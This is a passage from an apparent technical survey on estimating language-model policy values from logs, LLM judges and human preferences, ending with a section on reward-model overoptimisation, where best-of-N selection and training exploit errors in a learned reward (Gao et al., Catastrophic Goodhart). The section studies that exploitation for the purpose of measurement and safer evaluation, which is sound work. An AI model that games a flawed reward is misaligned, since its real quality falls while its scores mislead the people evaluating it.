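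They stabilised the weights by replacing them with a blend of functions that only rise or only fall with the judge's score. The effective sample size rose to between 82% and 95% of the log, but the method ranked only 47% of pairs of policies correctly, slightly worse than chance. An effective sample size of 95% means the weights are nearly equal, so every policy's estimated value is close to the old policy's, which leaves little information for ranking the policies.

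Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage. For each new policy, they defined a region containing 90% of its typical responses, and found that only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell inside it. By their formula, however, this low coverage would only double the standard error for the larger Llama model. Most of the 24-fold increase they estimate comes from differences between the two policies within the region.

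The probabilities were also unreliable. The copy of the base policy should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but the recalculated probabilities gave 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot separate this problem from poor coverage. Their simulations with exact probabilities show that response length alone can make the method fail. For moderately different policies, the share of logged responses in the typical region fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. Evaluators who can run the new policy avoid both problems by generating its answers and scoring those.

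### Ranking a new model without human votes

A more detailed model of the judge's biases could make reuse safer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, consider a new language model that judges have compared with older ones but people have not. People have compared the older models with each other, and those votes give each older model i a Bradley–Terry score θᵢ. The probability that a judge prefers model i's answer to model j's is a logistic function of

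c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ψ(xᵢ) − ψ(xⱼ).

The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about. The function ψ describes the judge's bias towards features x of an answer, such as length or formatting. Each judge has its own c and ψ, estimated from its comparisons of older models.

Suppose a judge prefers the new model's answers to an old model's 73% of the time, a logistic difference of 1.0. If the new model's extra length accounts for 0.6 of that difference and c is 0.8, the difference in human scores is (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so people would prefer the new model about 62% of the time.

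The key assumption is that c and ψ are the same for the new model as for the old ones. The new model may write longer answers than the old ones usually did, but the judge must reward length in the same way, and the recorded features must capture all of the judge's bias. If the judge also added 0.4 for the new model's style and no recorded feature captured this, people would be indifferent between the two models, but the method would still estimate a lead of 0.5.

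Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this assumption and three further conditions, the new model's human score is identified without any human votes on it. First, human votes must link all the older models, directly or through other models. Second, the features must not fully explain the differences in human scores. If better models always wrote longer answers, for example, nobody could separate a judge's bias toward length from its sensitivity to quality. Third, the new model's answers must resemble ones the judge has already compared.

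They also prove that judge comparisons cannot replace human ones entirely. As with the rewards in Section 3, the judges' choices don't determine the scale of the human scores, so only human votes can set it. With a fixed number of human votes, the uncertainty about a gap between two models never falls below a certain level, however many judge comparisons the evaluator collects. The exception is a gap of zero, which is zero on any scale, so more judge comparisons keep making a test for a tie more precise.

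The ANCHOR estimator corrects for first-step error in the human scores and in each judge's c and ψ. In simulations that satisfied its assumptions, its typical error was 0.095, compared with 0.177 for an evaluator who instead collected 150 human votes on the new model.

The results on real data were less favourable. Zhou and colleagues took 20 models from Chatbot Arena, treated each in turn as new, and compared the resulting scores with those based on all the human votes. ANCHOR's typical error was 0.182, against 0.287 for the next best method, which pools human and judge votes as if they were the same. ANCHOR placed models 0.55 ranks from their correct position on average, versus 0.85 for the best alternative.

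ANCHOR's 95% intervals contained the human-vote score for only 14 of the 20 models, compared with an expected 19 or so. The intervals' average width implies a standard error of 0.094, about half the typical error. The human-vote scores are also estimates, which accounts for some of the misses. But if the 23,284 votes were spread evenly, the standard errors of those scores would be only about 0.04, so they probably don't account for all of the misses.

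Another possible cause is a bias that the recorded features don't capture. In another simulation, Zhou and colleagues left a preference for length out of the model. The estimated scores stayed largely in the right order, but new models were ranked in the wrong places among the old ones. They suggest collecting some human votes on the new model to put an upper bound on how large such a hidden preference could be.

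## Can policies be compared without trusting a fitted reward?

An evaluator with human judgements of an old policy's responses can estimate a new policy's value in two ways. One is to fit a reward to the judgements and use the plug-in estimate, which inherits the reward's errors. The other is to reweight the old responses, which needs no fitted reward but is often very imprecise (Section 7). Orthogonal estimators combine the two so that small errors in the fitted reward have almost no effect on the result. They treat the reward as a nuisance quantity, meaning one the evaluator estimates only in order to estimate something else.

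### Cancelling the reward error

Suppose a log contains n prompts, each with a response yᵢ from the old policy π₀ and a human rating Rᵢ. For the new policy π, w(x, y) = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) is the importance weight from Section 7, and ŵ is its estimate. The estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ { E_π[r̂(xᵢ, y)] + ŵ(xᵢ, yᵢ)[Rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)] }.

The first term in braces is the average learned reward of the new policy's responses to prompt i. The second is the learned reward's error on the old response, weighted by how often the new policy would give that response.

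If r̂ is 0.1 too high on every response, the first term is 0.1 too high on average. With correct weights, the second term subtracts 0.1 and removes the bias. If the weights are all 10% too small, it subtracts only 0.09, which leaves a bias of 0.01. In general, when r̂ and ŵ come from separate data, the remaining bias is the average product of the two errors:

E_π₀[(ŵ − w)(r* − r̂)].

Halving both errors therefore cuts the bias to a quarter. If either the reward or the weights are exactly right, the bias is zero. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. Prediction-powered inference (Section 6) is a simple case where the labelled responses come from the policy itself, so every weight is known to equal 1.

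### Influence functions, cross-fitting and rates

Statisticians derive such corrections from an influence function, which measures how much a quantity would change if the population contained slightly more cases like a given one. For an average of 0.6, a case with a score of 1.0 has an influence of 0.4. For a policy value, the influence of a logged response is the expression in braces, calculated with the true reward and weights, minus V(π). The evaluator can therefore get a standard error from the spread of that expression's n values, without refitting the reward a thousand times as the bootstrap does.

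As in Section 7, the correction must use responses that the reward was not trained on. Cross-fitting ensures this. The evaluator splits the log into, say, five parts, fits the reward and the weights on four, and calculates the expressions in braces on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each part has been held out once.

The resulting interval doesn't account for the product of the two errors, so it is valid only if that product shrinks faster than the standard error. The usual condition is that both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000 responses, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so the fitted reward can be much less accurate than the final estimate.

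In Section 2's example, the bound on a neural reward's error shrinks only as m^(−1/6). If both errors shrank that slowly, their product would shrink as n^(−1/3), and more data would lower the interval's coverage. If the bias equals one standard error with 10,000 responses, a 95% interval has 83% coverage. With 640,000 responses, the bias would be two standard errors and coverage would be 48%.

Double robustness protects the estimate better than its confidence interval. If the reward is permanently wrong by 0.1, the estimate still converges as the weights improve, but its bias shrinks only as fast as the weighting error, which can be too slow for the interval to keep its stated coverage. The problem disappears when the evaluator knows the weights exactly, because the product of the reward and weighting errors is then zero however bad the reward is.

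### Reusing logged preferences

Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, apply these ideas to human rankings. Their log contains lists of K responses from an old model and people's ranking of each list. They define a policy's value as the probability that the first response in its list is the one people like best.

People's preferences depend on which responses are in the list but not on their order, and Bhargava and colleagues use this to reduce the variance. Suppose a list contains responses 1 and 2, people prefer response 1, and the new policy would put it first 70% of the time. The estimator credits the new policy with 0.7 whichever order the old policy used. The weights then depend only on how often each policy produces that set of responses, so they are less extreme.

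In simulations by Bhargava and colleagues with seven possible responses per prompt, the doubly robust estimators were the most accurate when the reward model had the right form. When they added noise to the model's features, the plug-in estimate became less accurate than reweighting, while the doubly robust estimators lost less accuracy.

Another experiment used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, with Phi3 as the old policy and mixtures of Phi3 and Llama 3 as the new ones. Reweighting by sets was the most accurate method for lists of more than two responses. For pairs, the plug-in estimate did well because the true values were mostly close to 0.5, so a constant guess of 0.5 would also have worked.

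Their definition of value compares a policy's first response only with that policy's other responses. With lists of two, any policy whose responses are all equal in quality scores 0.5, whether they are excellent or poor. An estimate of this value could therefore be perfectly accurate and still not show which policy people would prefer.

A more useful target is the probability that people prefer the new policy's response to the old policy's. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate this win rate from pairs of responses that both came from the old policy. They first fit a model ĝ of the probability that a person prefers the first response. The plug-in estimate applies ĝ to the new policy's responses, and each logged comparison then adds a correction of

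½[ŵ(x, y₁) − ŵ(x, y₂)](Z − ĝ),

where Z is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the new policy gives the first response twice as often as the old policy and the second half as often. If the person preferred the first response and ĝ was 0.6, the correction is ½ × (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.30.

The estimate converges to the true win rate if either ĝ or the old policy's probabilities are correct. It doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, so it can handle circular preferences. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) makes the same point about policies that generate several responses and keep the best. But a win rate doesn't measure how much better one response is than another (Section 3), so it can't replace the average reward when that matters.

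### Choosing a score before estimating it

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to rankings of many models. Let μ_jk(x) be the probability that people prefer model j's response to model k's on prompt x. The evaluator chooses a function F that turns these probabilities into scores, and the target is F's average over prompts, θ = E[F(μ(x))].

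Preferences between models can be turned into scores in at least three ways. A model's Borda score is its average probability of beating each of the others. The Bradley–Terry projection gives the scores whose differences best fit the log-odds of the preferences, even if the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rank centrality is the share of time a person would spend on each model if they kept switching between models, usually towards ones they prefer.

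Suppose people prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 80% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, on every prompt.

| Target score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.675 | 0.665 | 0.160 |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 0.53 | 0.60 | −1.13 |
| Rank centrality | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Model A ranks first on two of the scores and model B on the other, because log-odds weight B's large margin over C more heavily. More data would not resolve this disagreement. The evaluator has to decide which score represents the quality of interest.

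For any smooth F, the debiased estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ { F(μ̂(xᵢ)) + Σ_jk [s_ijk / ê_jk(xᵢ)] J_jk [y_ijk − μ̂_jk(xᵢ)] }.

Here s is 1 if people compared models j and k on prompt i and 0 otherwise, and ê is the estimated probability that they would. The outcome y is 1 if they preferred j and 0 otherwise, and J is the rate at which the score changes with μ_jk. Suppose A beat B on a prompt where μ̂ was 0.6 and ê was 0.25. With three models, J is 0.5 for A's Borda score, so the correction for that prompt is (1 − 0.6) × 0.5/0.25 = 0.8. A prompt with no comparison adds no correction because s is 0.

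An LLM judge can help even if we don't assume its judgments are correct. Frauen and colleagues use its predicted preference as an extra input to the model that estimates μ. If the judge is useless, the model should learn to ignore that input. In their simulations, better judges reduced the error of all the debiased estimates.

They tested the formula on simulated comparisons with wins, losses and ties, using the same fitted probabilities for the plug-in and debiased estimates. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals over 100 runs.

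| Target score | Plug-in, n = 1,000 | Debiased, n = 1,000 | Plug-in, n = 3,000 | Debiased, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 17% | 94% | 15% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 9% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | 12% | 91% | 5% | 95% |

Debiasing also cut the estimation error by about half or more. It worked least well for the Bradley–Terry projection, whose coverage was only 85% with 2,000 prompts. One possible reason is that log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1, so a small error in a probability shifts them about five times as much at 0.95 as at 0.5.

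The estimate that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was the most precise when the model held, but the projection was more accurate when it didn't. Evaluators can also choose which pairs to label, favouring those that people disagree on and that the score is sensitive to. With 2,000 labels, this reduced the squared error by 4% to 15% compared with random selection, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

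On real Chatbot Arena votes covering 32,980 prompts and 20 models, the plug-in and debiased scores were similar, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width. The true scores are unknown, so this test can't show whether the debiased intervals were right. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if each prompt had one comparison between a randomly chosen pair, each error in the fitted probabilities would have a weight of 190.

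### Models that people never compared directly

*Fisher Random Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but lets each language model's score vary with the prompt. It estimates the average difference in score between two models over a chosen domain, such as questions about anatomy. If people never compared models A and B, there are no errors on that pair to calculate a correction from. Zhang and colleagues instead add up the corrections along a chain of comparisons, such as A with C and C with B.

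The method averages over all possible chains of comparisons. Its weights come from a random walk that favours comparisons with closer to even odds, because these carry more Fisher information. When there are many models, the resulting estimate has close to the lowest possible variance. In simulations with 20 to 80 models, its 95% intervals contained the true value roughly 95% of the time.

The variance behaves like the resistance between two points in an electrical network, where each compared pair is a wire and extra routes lower the resistance. Suppose there are five models and every comparison is equally informative. If people compare all ten pairs, the resistance between any two models is 0.4. If they compare only five pairs, arranged in a ring, the resistance is 0.8 between neighbours and 1.2 between other models, so the part of the variance that comes from the comparisons doubles for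 neighbours and triples for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues tried both designs with Alpaca, LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4o on 500 medical and biological questions from the MMLU benchmark. GPT-4o was consistently the best when all ten pairs were compared, and fewer differences were significant with the ring. GPT-4 judged every comparison, so the scores measure its preferences. Each pair of models answered every question 100 times, and the method treats the resulting 50,000 comparisons for each pair as if their prompts were independent. The intervals therefore understate how much the results might change with new questions.

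This estimator is not doubly robust. Its weights come from the same fitted scores as the plug-in estimate, so the remaining bias depends on the square of the error in those scores. If the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, correct weights can't make up for it.

### Value differences from behaviour alone

In some problems, the only data is a record of what someone did, with no ratings or comparisons. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that such a record can determine differences in value between policies without determining the reward.

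They assume that the person or system chooses by a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely but leaves every action possible. In a one-step task, the probability of action a in situation s is

π₀(a | s) = exp(r(a, s)) / Σ_b exp(r(b, s)).

Taking logarithms gives log π₀(a | s) = r(a, s) − c(s), where c(s) is the logarithm of the sum. Because c(s) is the same for every action, the log-probability can replace the reward in any comparison of policies that face the same situations.

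Suppose three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The softmax of these rewards gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, whose logarithms are −0.68, −1.18 and −1.68. Policy A chooses the actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and policy B chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The policies' average rewards are 0.75 and 0.35, a difference of 0.40. Their average log-probabilities are −0.93 and −1.33, which also differ by 0.40.

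When actions affect later situations, the log-probability becomes

log π₀(a | s) = r(a, s) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

V(s) is the long-run value of being in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. When we add up the discounted log-probabilities, the V terms from neighbouring steps cancel. For example, the first step contributes γV(s₁) and the second contributes −γV(s₁). The only V term left is −V(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts in the same situation.

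The cancellation holds only if we evaluate the policies with the same discount and environment that shaped the recorded behaviour. The behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward, so van der Laan and colleagues fix it by convention. If people choose more consistently in some situations than in others, the comparison can have the wrong sign, as in Section 3.

The evaluator still has to estimate π₀. In the one-step case, the corrected estimate for policy π is

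(1/n) Σᵢ { Σ_a π(a | sᵢ) log π̂₀(a | sᵢ) + π(aᵢ | sᵢ)/π̂₀(aᵢ | sᵢ) − 1 }.

Suppose π always takes an action whose true probability under π₀ is 0.50, but the evaluator estimates it as 0.45. The true log-probability is −0.693 and the plug-in value is −0.799. The action occurs more often in the record than the evaluator predicted, so the correction averages 0.50/0.45 − 1 = 0.111. Adding it to the plug-in value gives −0.687, which reduces the error from 0.105 to 0.006.

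With several steps, the evaluator also has to estimate the long-run value of each action and how often the new policy would reach each situation. The usual conditions are cross-fitting, an error in log π̂₀ that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), and sufficiently small products of the other errors. In simulations with 10,000 recorded sequences, the correction reduced the bias for a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014. Coverage was 94% with 2,500 sequences, 91% with 5,000, and 97% with 10,000.

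Every action must also have at least some minimum probability in every situation. That is plausible for a choice among four actions, but not for a language model's next token, since most tokens have almost no chance of appearing at a given point. Even if the condition held, a language model's log-probabilities would give the reward implied by its behaviour, which may differ from what people value.

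One of the paper's applications shows why the meaning of "value" matters. Van der Laan and colleagues reconstructed 731 episodes of illness from a 1987 American survey and estimated the effect of ruling out doctor visits for the first three days. The estimated value rose by 0.38, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.46. If value measured welfare, this increase would mean that patients benefit from losing access to a doctor.

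The reward in this model leaves out the part of each choice that looks random to the researcher, such as a patient's particular reason for a visit on a given day. Suppose staying at home has a reward of 0 and a visit −1.5. The softmax rule predicts a visit 18% of the time, for an average reward of −0.27. Banning visits raises the average to 0, even though the people who made visits had reasons to want them. The estimate may be accurate for the value as defined, but that value doesn't include those reasons, which matter to patients.

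### Overlap and representative judgements

A correction can use only the errors that appear in the log. Suppose the learned reward overrates one style by 0.3, and 10% of a new policy's responses are in that style. This gives a plug-in bias of 0.03. If the style never appears in the log, the correction removes none of this bias, however large the log is.

If the style makes up 0.1% of 10,000 logged responses, the correction relies on ten responses, each with a weight of 100. With ratings that have a standard deviation of 0.5, those ten alone give the estimate a standard error of about 0.016. Frauen and colleagues suggest limiting extreme weights to make estimates more stable, but a limit of 20 would remove only a fifth of the bias from the learned reward, leaving 0.024.

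The sets of prompts must overlap too. Zhang and colleagues reweighted clinical knowledge questions to resemble other topics and compared the results with direct tests on those topics. The results matched closely for college medicine, whose questions are similar to the clinical knowledge questions, but differed noticeably for medical genetics.

The judgements must also represent the people whose preferences the evaluator wants to measure. Frauen and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is recorded doesn't depend on which response the person prefers. Suppose users are evenly split between two models, but those who prefer A vote twice as often as those who prefer B. A then wins 67% of the recorded votes, and the debiased estimate converges to that figure instead of 50%.

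An evaluator depends least on the fitted reward when a site assigns models to users at random and records the assignment probabilities. The weights are then known, so a poor preference model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But this design requires human votes on every model, including the new one. With only old judgements, an evaluator must either estimate how the new policy's responses differ from the old ones or trust the fitted reward where the log has no data.

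## What changes when the policy was optimised against the reward?

Developers often use a learned reward to improve a policy. They may train the policy to score well, or generate several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods favour responses that people like, but also responses that the reward scores too highly. If an evaluator then scores the improved policy with the same reward, the plug-in estimate will usually be too high, even if the reward was unbiased on the original policy.

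### Selecting for positive error

The simplest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a base policy generates N responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. Suppose the true rewards of the base policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learned reward adds an independent error with the same distribution. The learned rewards then have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 responses has an expected learned reward of 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

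Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a high score is real. If the true reward and the error are independent, normal and zero on average, a response with score s has an expected true reward of

s × Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)].

The true reward and the error have equal variances here, so half of the expected score is true reward. The best of 16 has an expected true reward of 1.25. The best of 100 has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected true reward of 1.77.

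An evaluator who checked this reward on the base policy would find no bias, however many labels they collected. But after best-of-16 selection, the first-step error is +1.25. With 10,000 prompts, the naive 95% interval would be about 2.50 ± 0.015. The error can also reverse a ranking. A rival developer's policy that reached a true value of 1.5 without using this reward would score about 1.5 and rank below the best-of-16 policy, whose true value is only 1.25.

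A calibration map (Section 7) could in principle remove this bias. Best-of-N selection depends only on scores, so a response that scores 3 has the same expected true reward, 1.5, whether or not it was selected. But the evaluator needs labels on responses that score as high as the selected ones. Among 200 labelled responses from the base policy, only about one would score above 3.55, the average score of the best of 100 responses. Training raises a further problem because a trained policy may write kinds of responses that the base policy never wrote.

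### When the true value falls

With normal errors, the true reward keeps rising as N grows, but more slowly than the score. Rare, large errors can make the true reward fall. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right on 99% of the base policy's responses, whose true rewards again have mean 0 and variance 1. Because of a flaw in the learned reward, the other 1% get a score of 10 although their true reward is −1. The table compares this learned reward with the one with normal errors.

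| N | Score, normal errors | True reward, normal errors | Score, rare flaw | True reward, rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.99 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

At N = 16 responses per prompt, the flawed reward selects slightly better responses than the noisy one. At N = 100, 63% of prompts have at least one response that exploits the flaw, and the system always picks one of them.

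In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the outcome can depend on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. They assume that the errors are independent of the true reward and consider responses that score above some threshold. If the errors have light enough tails and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of these responses grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and the true reward has much lighter ones, the average falls back to that of the base policy, because an extreme score then almost always comes from an ordinary response with an extreme error.

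Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the base policy. They measure the distance by KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the new policy's responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not stop the policy from exploiting reward errors when those errors have heavy tails. For example, if a policy replaces only 1% of its responses with one whose score is 1,000 points too high, the error raises its average score by 10 points.

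Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The larger has 7 billion parameters, and its scores for a chatbot's responses looked roughly normally distributed. This suggests, but does not prove, that its errors are light-tailed. They also doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward. A systematic error, such as rewarding length more than people value it (Section 3), can do harm even if errors are light-tailed.

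### What Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored them.

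The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets the later decline. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

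Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later in optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between the learned reward and the gold score. Independent normal errors cannot explain a falling gold score, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

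Their experiment leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the results may not carry over to human judgements, because reward models may be strongly correlated with one another.

### What later work changed

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) later found the same decline without a gold model, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. As N grew, the learned reward of the selected answers kept rising, but their accuracy eventually fell.

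Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a threshold, even if the learned reward has a small mean squared error on the base policy's responses. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 can mean an error of 1 on 1% of responses and none on the rest, as with the rare flaw above. They propose an alternative that limits how strongly responses that are rare under the base policy are favoured, and prove that its performance does not degrade as N grows.

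Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the decline depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. Because the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, ten times as many comparisons would support at most about ten times as large an N.

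They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N up to 8,192. The best gold score at each M closely followed √log M, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. √log M rises by only 40% over this range. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth.

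### Checking with a second reward model

An evaluator can avoid the selection effect by scoring the optimised policy with a different reward model, if the two models' errors are independent. In the normal example, the second model's errors on the selected responses would average zero, so its average score for the best of 16 would be the true value of 1.25.

If the two models' errors have equal variances and correlation ρ, the second model overstates the value by ρ × 1.25. With ρ = 0.8, its estimate would be 2.25, only slightly less than the first model's 2.50. Two models trained on the same comparisons are likely to have strongly correlated errors, because their training data contains the same sampling noise and the same annotators' mistakes. Training the second model on new comparisons from those annotators would remove the shared sampling noise but not the mistakes the annotators make consistently.

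A second score much lower than the first suggests that selection has inflated the first, but a close match proves little (Section 5).

### Using old labels to evaluate best-of-N

Suppose a company has a log of 4,000 prompts, each with one model response and a trusted label for that response, and wants to estimate the value of best-of-N sampling from that model. The doubly robust estimator (Section 8) could correct the learned reward with these labels, but its importance weights require the probability of each response. Many companies can use a model only through an interface that does not provide probabilities.

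*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* replaces the probabilities with ranks. A logged response wins a best-of-N draw only if the other N − 1 responses score lower. Let F be the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt scores lower than the logged one. If no two responses have the same score, the importance weight is

w = N × F^(N−1).

For N = 8, a response that outscores 90% of fresh ones has a weight of 8 × 0.9⁷ = 3.8, and one that outscores half of them has 0.06. For N = 256, a response that outscores 99% has a weight of 20, and one that outscores 90% has almost zero.

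The evaluator generates M further responses to each prompt and scores them. If L of them score lower than the logged response, the estimated weight is N times the share of all groups of N − 1 fresh responses that contain only lower-scoring ones:

ŵ = N × C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimate is unbiased for any M of at least N − 1. Section 8's remaining bias, the average product of the reward and weight errors, is therefore zero, and the interval is valid in large samples however wrong the learned reward is. The same fresh responses serve for every N.

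The method's synthetic test has 24 possible responses, 16 good and 8 bad. The base policy gives the bad ones 4% of the time, and the score used for selection overrates them by 0.65. The true value rises from 0.68 for the base policy to 0.75 at N = 8, then falls to 0.29 at N = 256. The evaluator computes the plug-in estimate with a separate learned reward, which overrates the bad responses by 0.4. The table gives results from 300 repetitions with 4,096 logged responses each.

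| N | Estimator | Bias | Width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Plug-in | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Reweighting only | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Corrected | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Plug-in | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 256 | Reweighting only | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Corrected | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

At N = 256, the plug-in estimate is about 0.66, which shows almost none of the damage. The corrected interval is more than a hundred times as wide as the plug-in interval, but it would typically run from about 0.06 to 0.52, well below the base policy's 0.68.

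The GSM8K tests combined three language models with two reward models. The plug-in estimate used a favourable learned reward, a map from the selecting reward model's scores to correctness, fitted on 3,500 other problems. Its intervals still never contained the true accuracy from N = 4 upwards in any of the six combinations. One likely reason is that the map pools all the problems. A high score often means that a problem is easy, but the highest-scoring answer to a hard problem may still be wrong. Two learned rewards that did not use the selecting reward model's scores, tested with only one of the two reward models, also gave zero coverage at N = 256.

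The corrected estimator had close to 95% coverage for most values of N, but only 75% to 90% at N = 256, where the 3,973 logged labels carried only as much information as about 25 equally weighted ones. The plug-in estimate was closer to the truth on average in all six combinations at N = 256, with typical errors of 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.04 to 0.10 for the corrected estimator. But the plug-in interval was never wider than 0.007, which is too narrow for errors that large.

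When an evaluator can get new labels, using them is far more efficient than the correction at large N. At N = 256, the widest corrected interval extended 0.18 either side of the estimate, and about 30 labels on responses selected by best-of-256 would give the same precision. The rank formula also applies only to best-of-N, so evaluating a policy changed by training requires either response probabilities or labels on that policy's own responses.

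### Choosing N without making the policy worse

Picking the N with the highest estimated value creates another selection effect, from sampling error (Section 4). The experiments used N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, which gives eight alternatives to the base policy. If none of them were an improvement and their estimates were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of eight separate 95% lower bounds was above zero.

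Simultaneous bounds have a 95% probability of all holding. For each N, the lower bound on the improvement over the base policy is the estimated improvement minus c standard errors. To find c, the evaluator gives each prompt a random weight with mean zero, calculates the resulting error for every N in standard errors, and records the largest. The evaluator repeats this 2,000 times and takes the 95% quantile of the recorded values. With a single value of N, c would be 1.64. With eight independent estimates it would be 2.49, but here it is lower than 2.49 because the estimates share the same prompts.

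The safe rule in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation* picks the N with the highest lower bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. In large samples, it makes the policy worse at most 5% of the time. The table shows two of the GSM8K combinations, with gains in percentage points of accuracy. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker reward model, OASST, no other N beats N = 1. For Gemma-2-2B with the stronger reward model, Skywork, N = 256 is best.

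| Rule for choosing N | Gain, Qwen with OASST | Harmful choices, Qwen with OASST | Gain, Gemma with Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | −1.50 | 100% | 23.71 |
| Highest plug-in estimate | −0.28 | 100% | 23.71 |
| Highest corrected estimate | −0.82 | 73% | 22.91 |
| Safe rule with corrected estimate | −0.19 | 14% | 20.57 |

The safe rule prevented most of the harm but exceeded its 5% limit, probably because the corrected intervals are too narrow at large N. Allowing N = 512 raised the harmful share to 33%. The rule also lowered accuracy by about three points when the reward model was good. In the synthetic test, where the learned reward overrated the bad responses by 0.6, the plug-in estimate usually led to N = 256 and a loss of 0.38. The safe rule gained 0.067 out of a possible 0.071.

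### Does held-out accuracy help?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of new comparisons it ranks correctly. In the normal example, this number determines how much of a score gain is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relationship, which amounts to

real share = cos²(π(1 − accuracy)).

The real share is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% (as in the example with equal variances), and 90% at 90%. These figures assume error-free labels, and annotator mistakes would lower the measured accuracy.

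The formula fails badly for rare flaws. The reward that overrates 1% of responses ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, because few pairs contain an overrated response. Yet best-of-1,000 selection with this reward gives worse results than no selection.

Wen and colleagues tested how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the quality of the policy optimised against it. They used ten reward models, all based on the same language model but trained with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, then measured how much of the attainable gain each optimised policy achieved. The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but policies trained on similarly accurate rewards could achieve very different gains. For reinforcement learning, accuracy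 was most informative when the test pairs compared very good responses with middling ones, because these comparisons are closer to the choices a trained policy faces.

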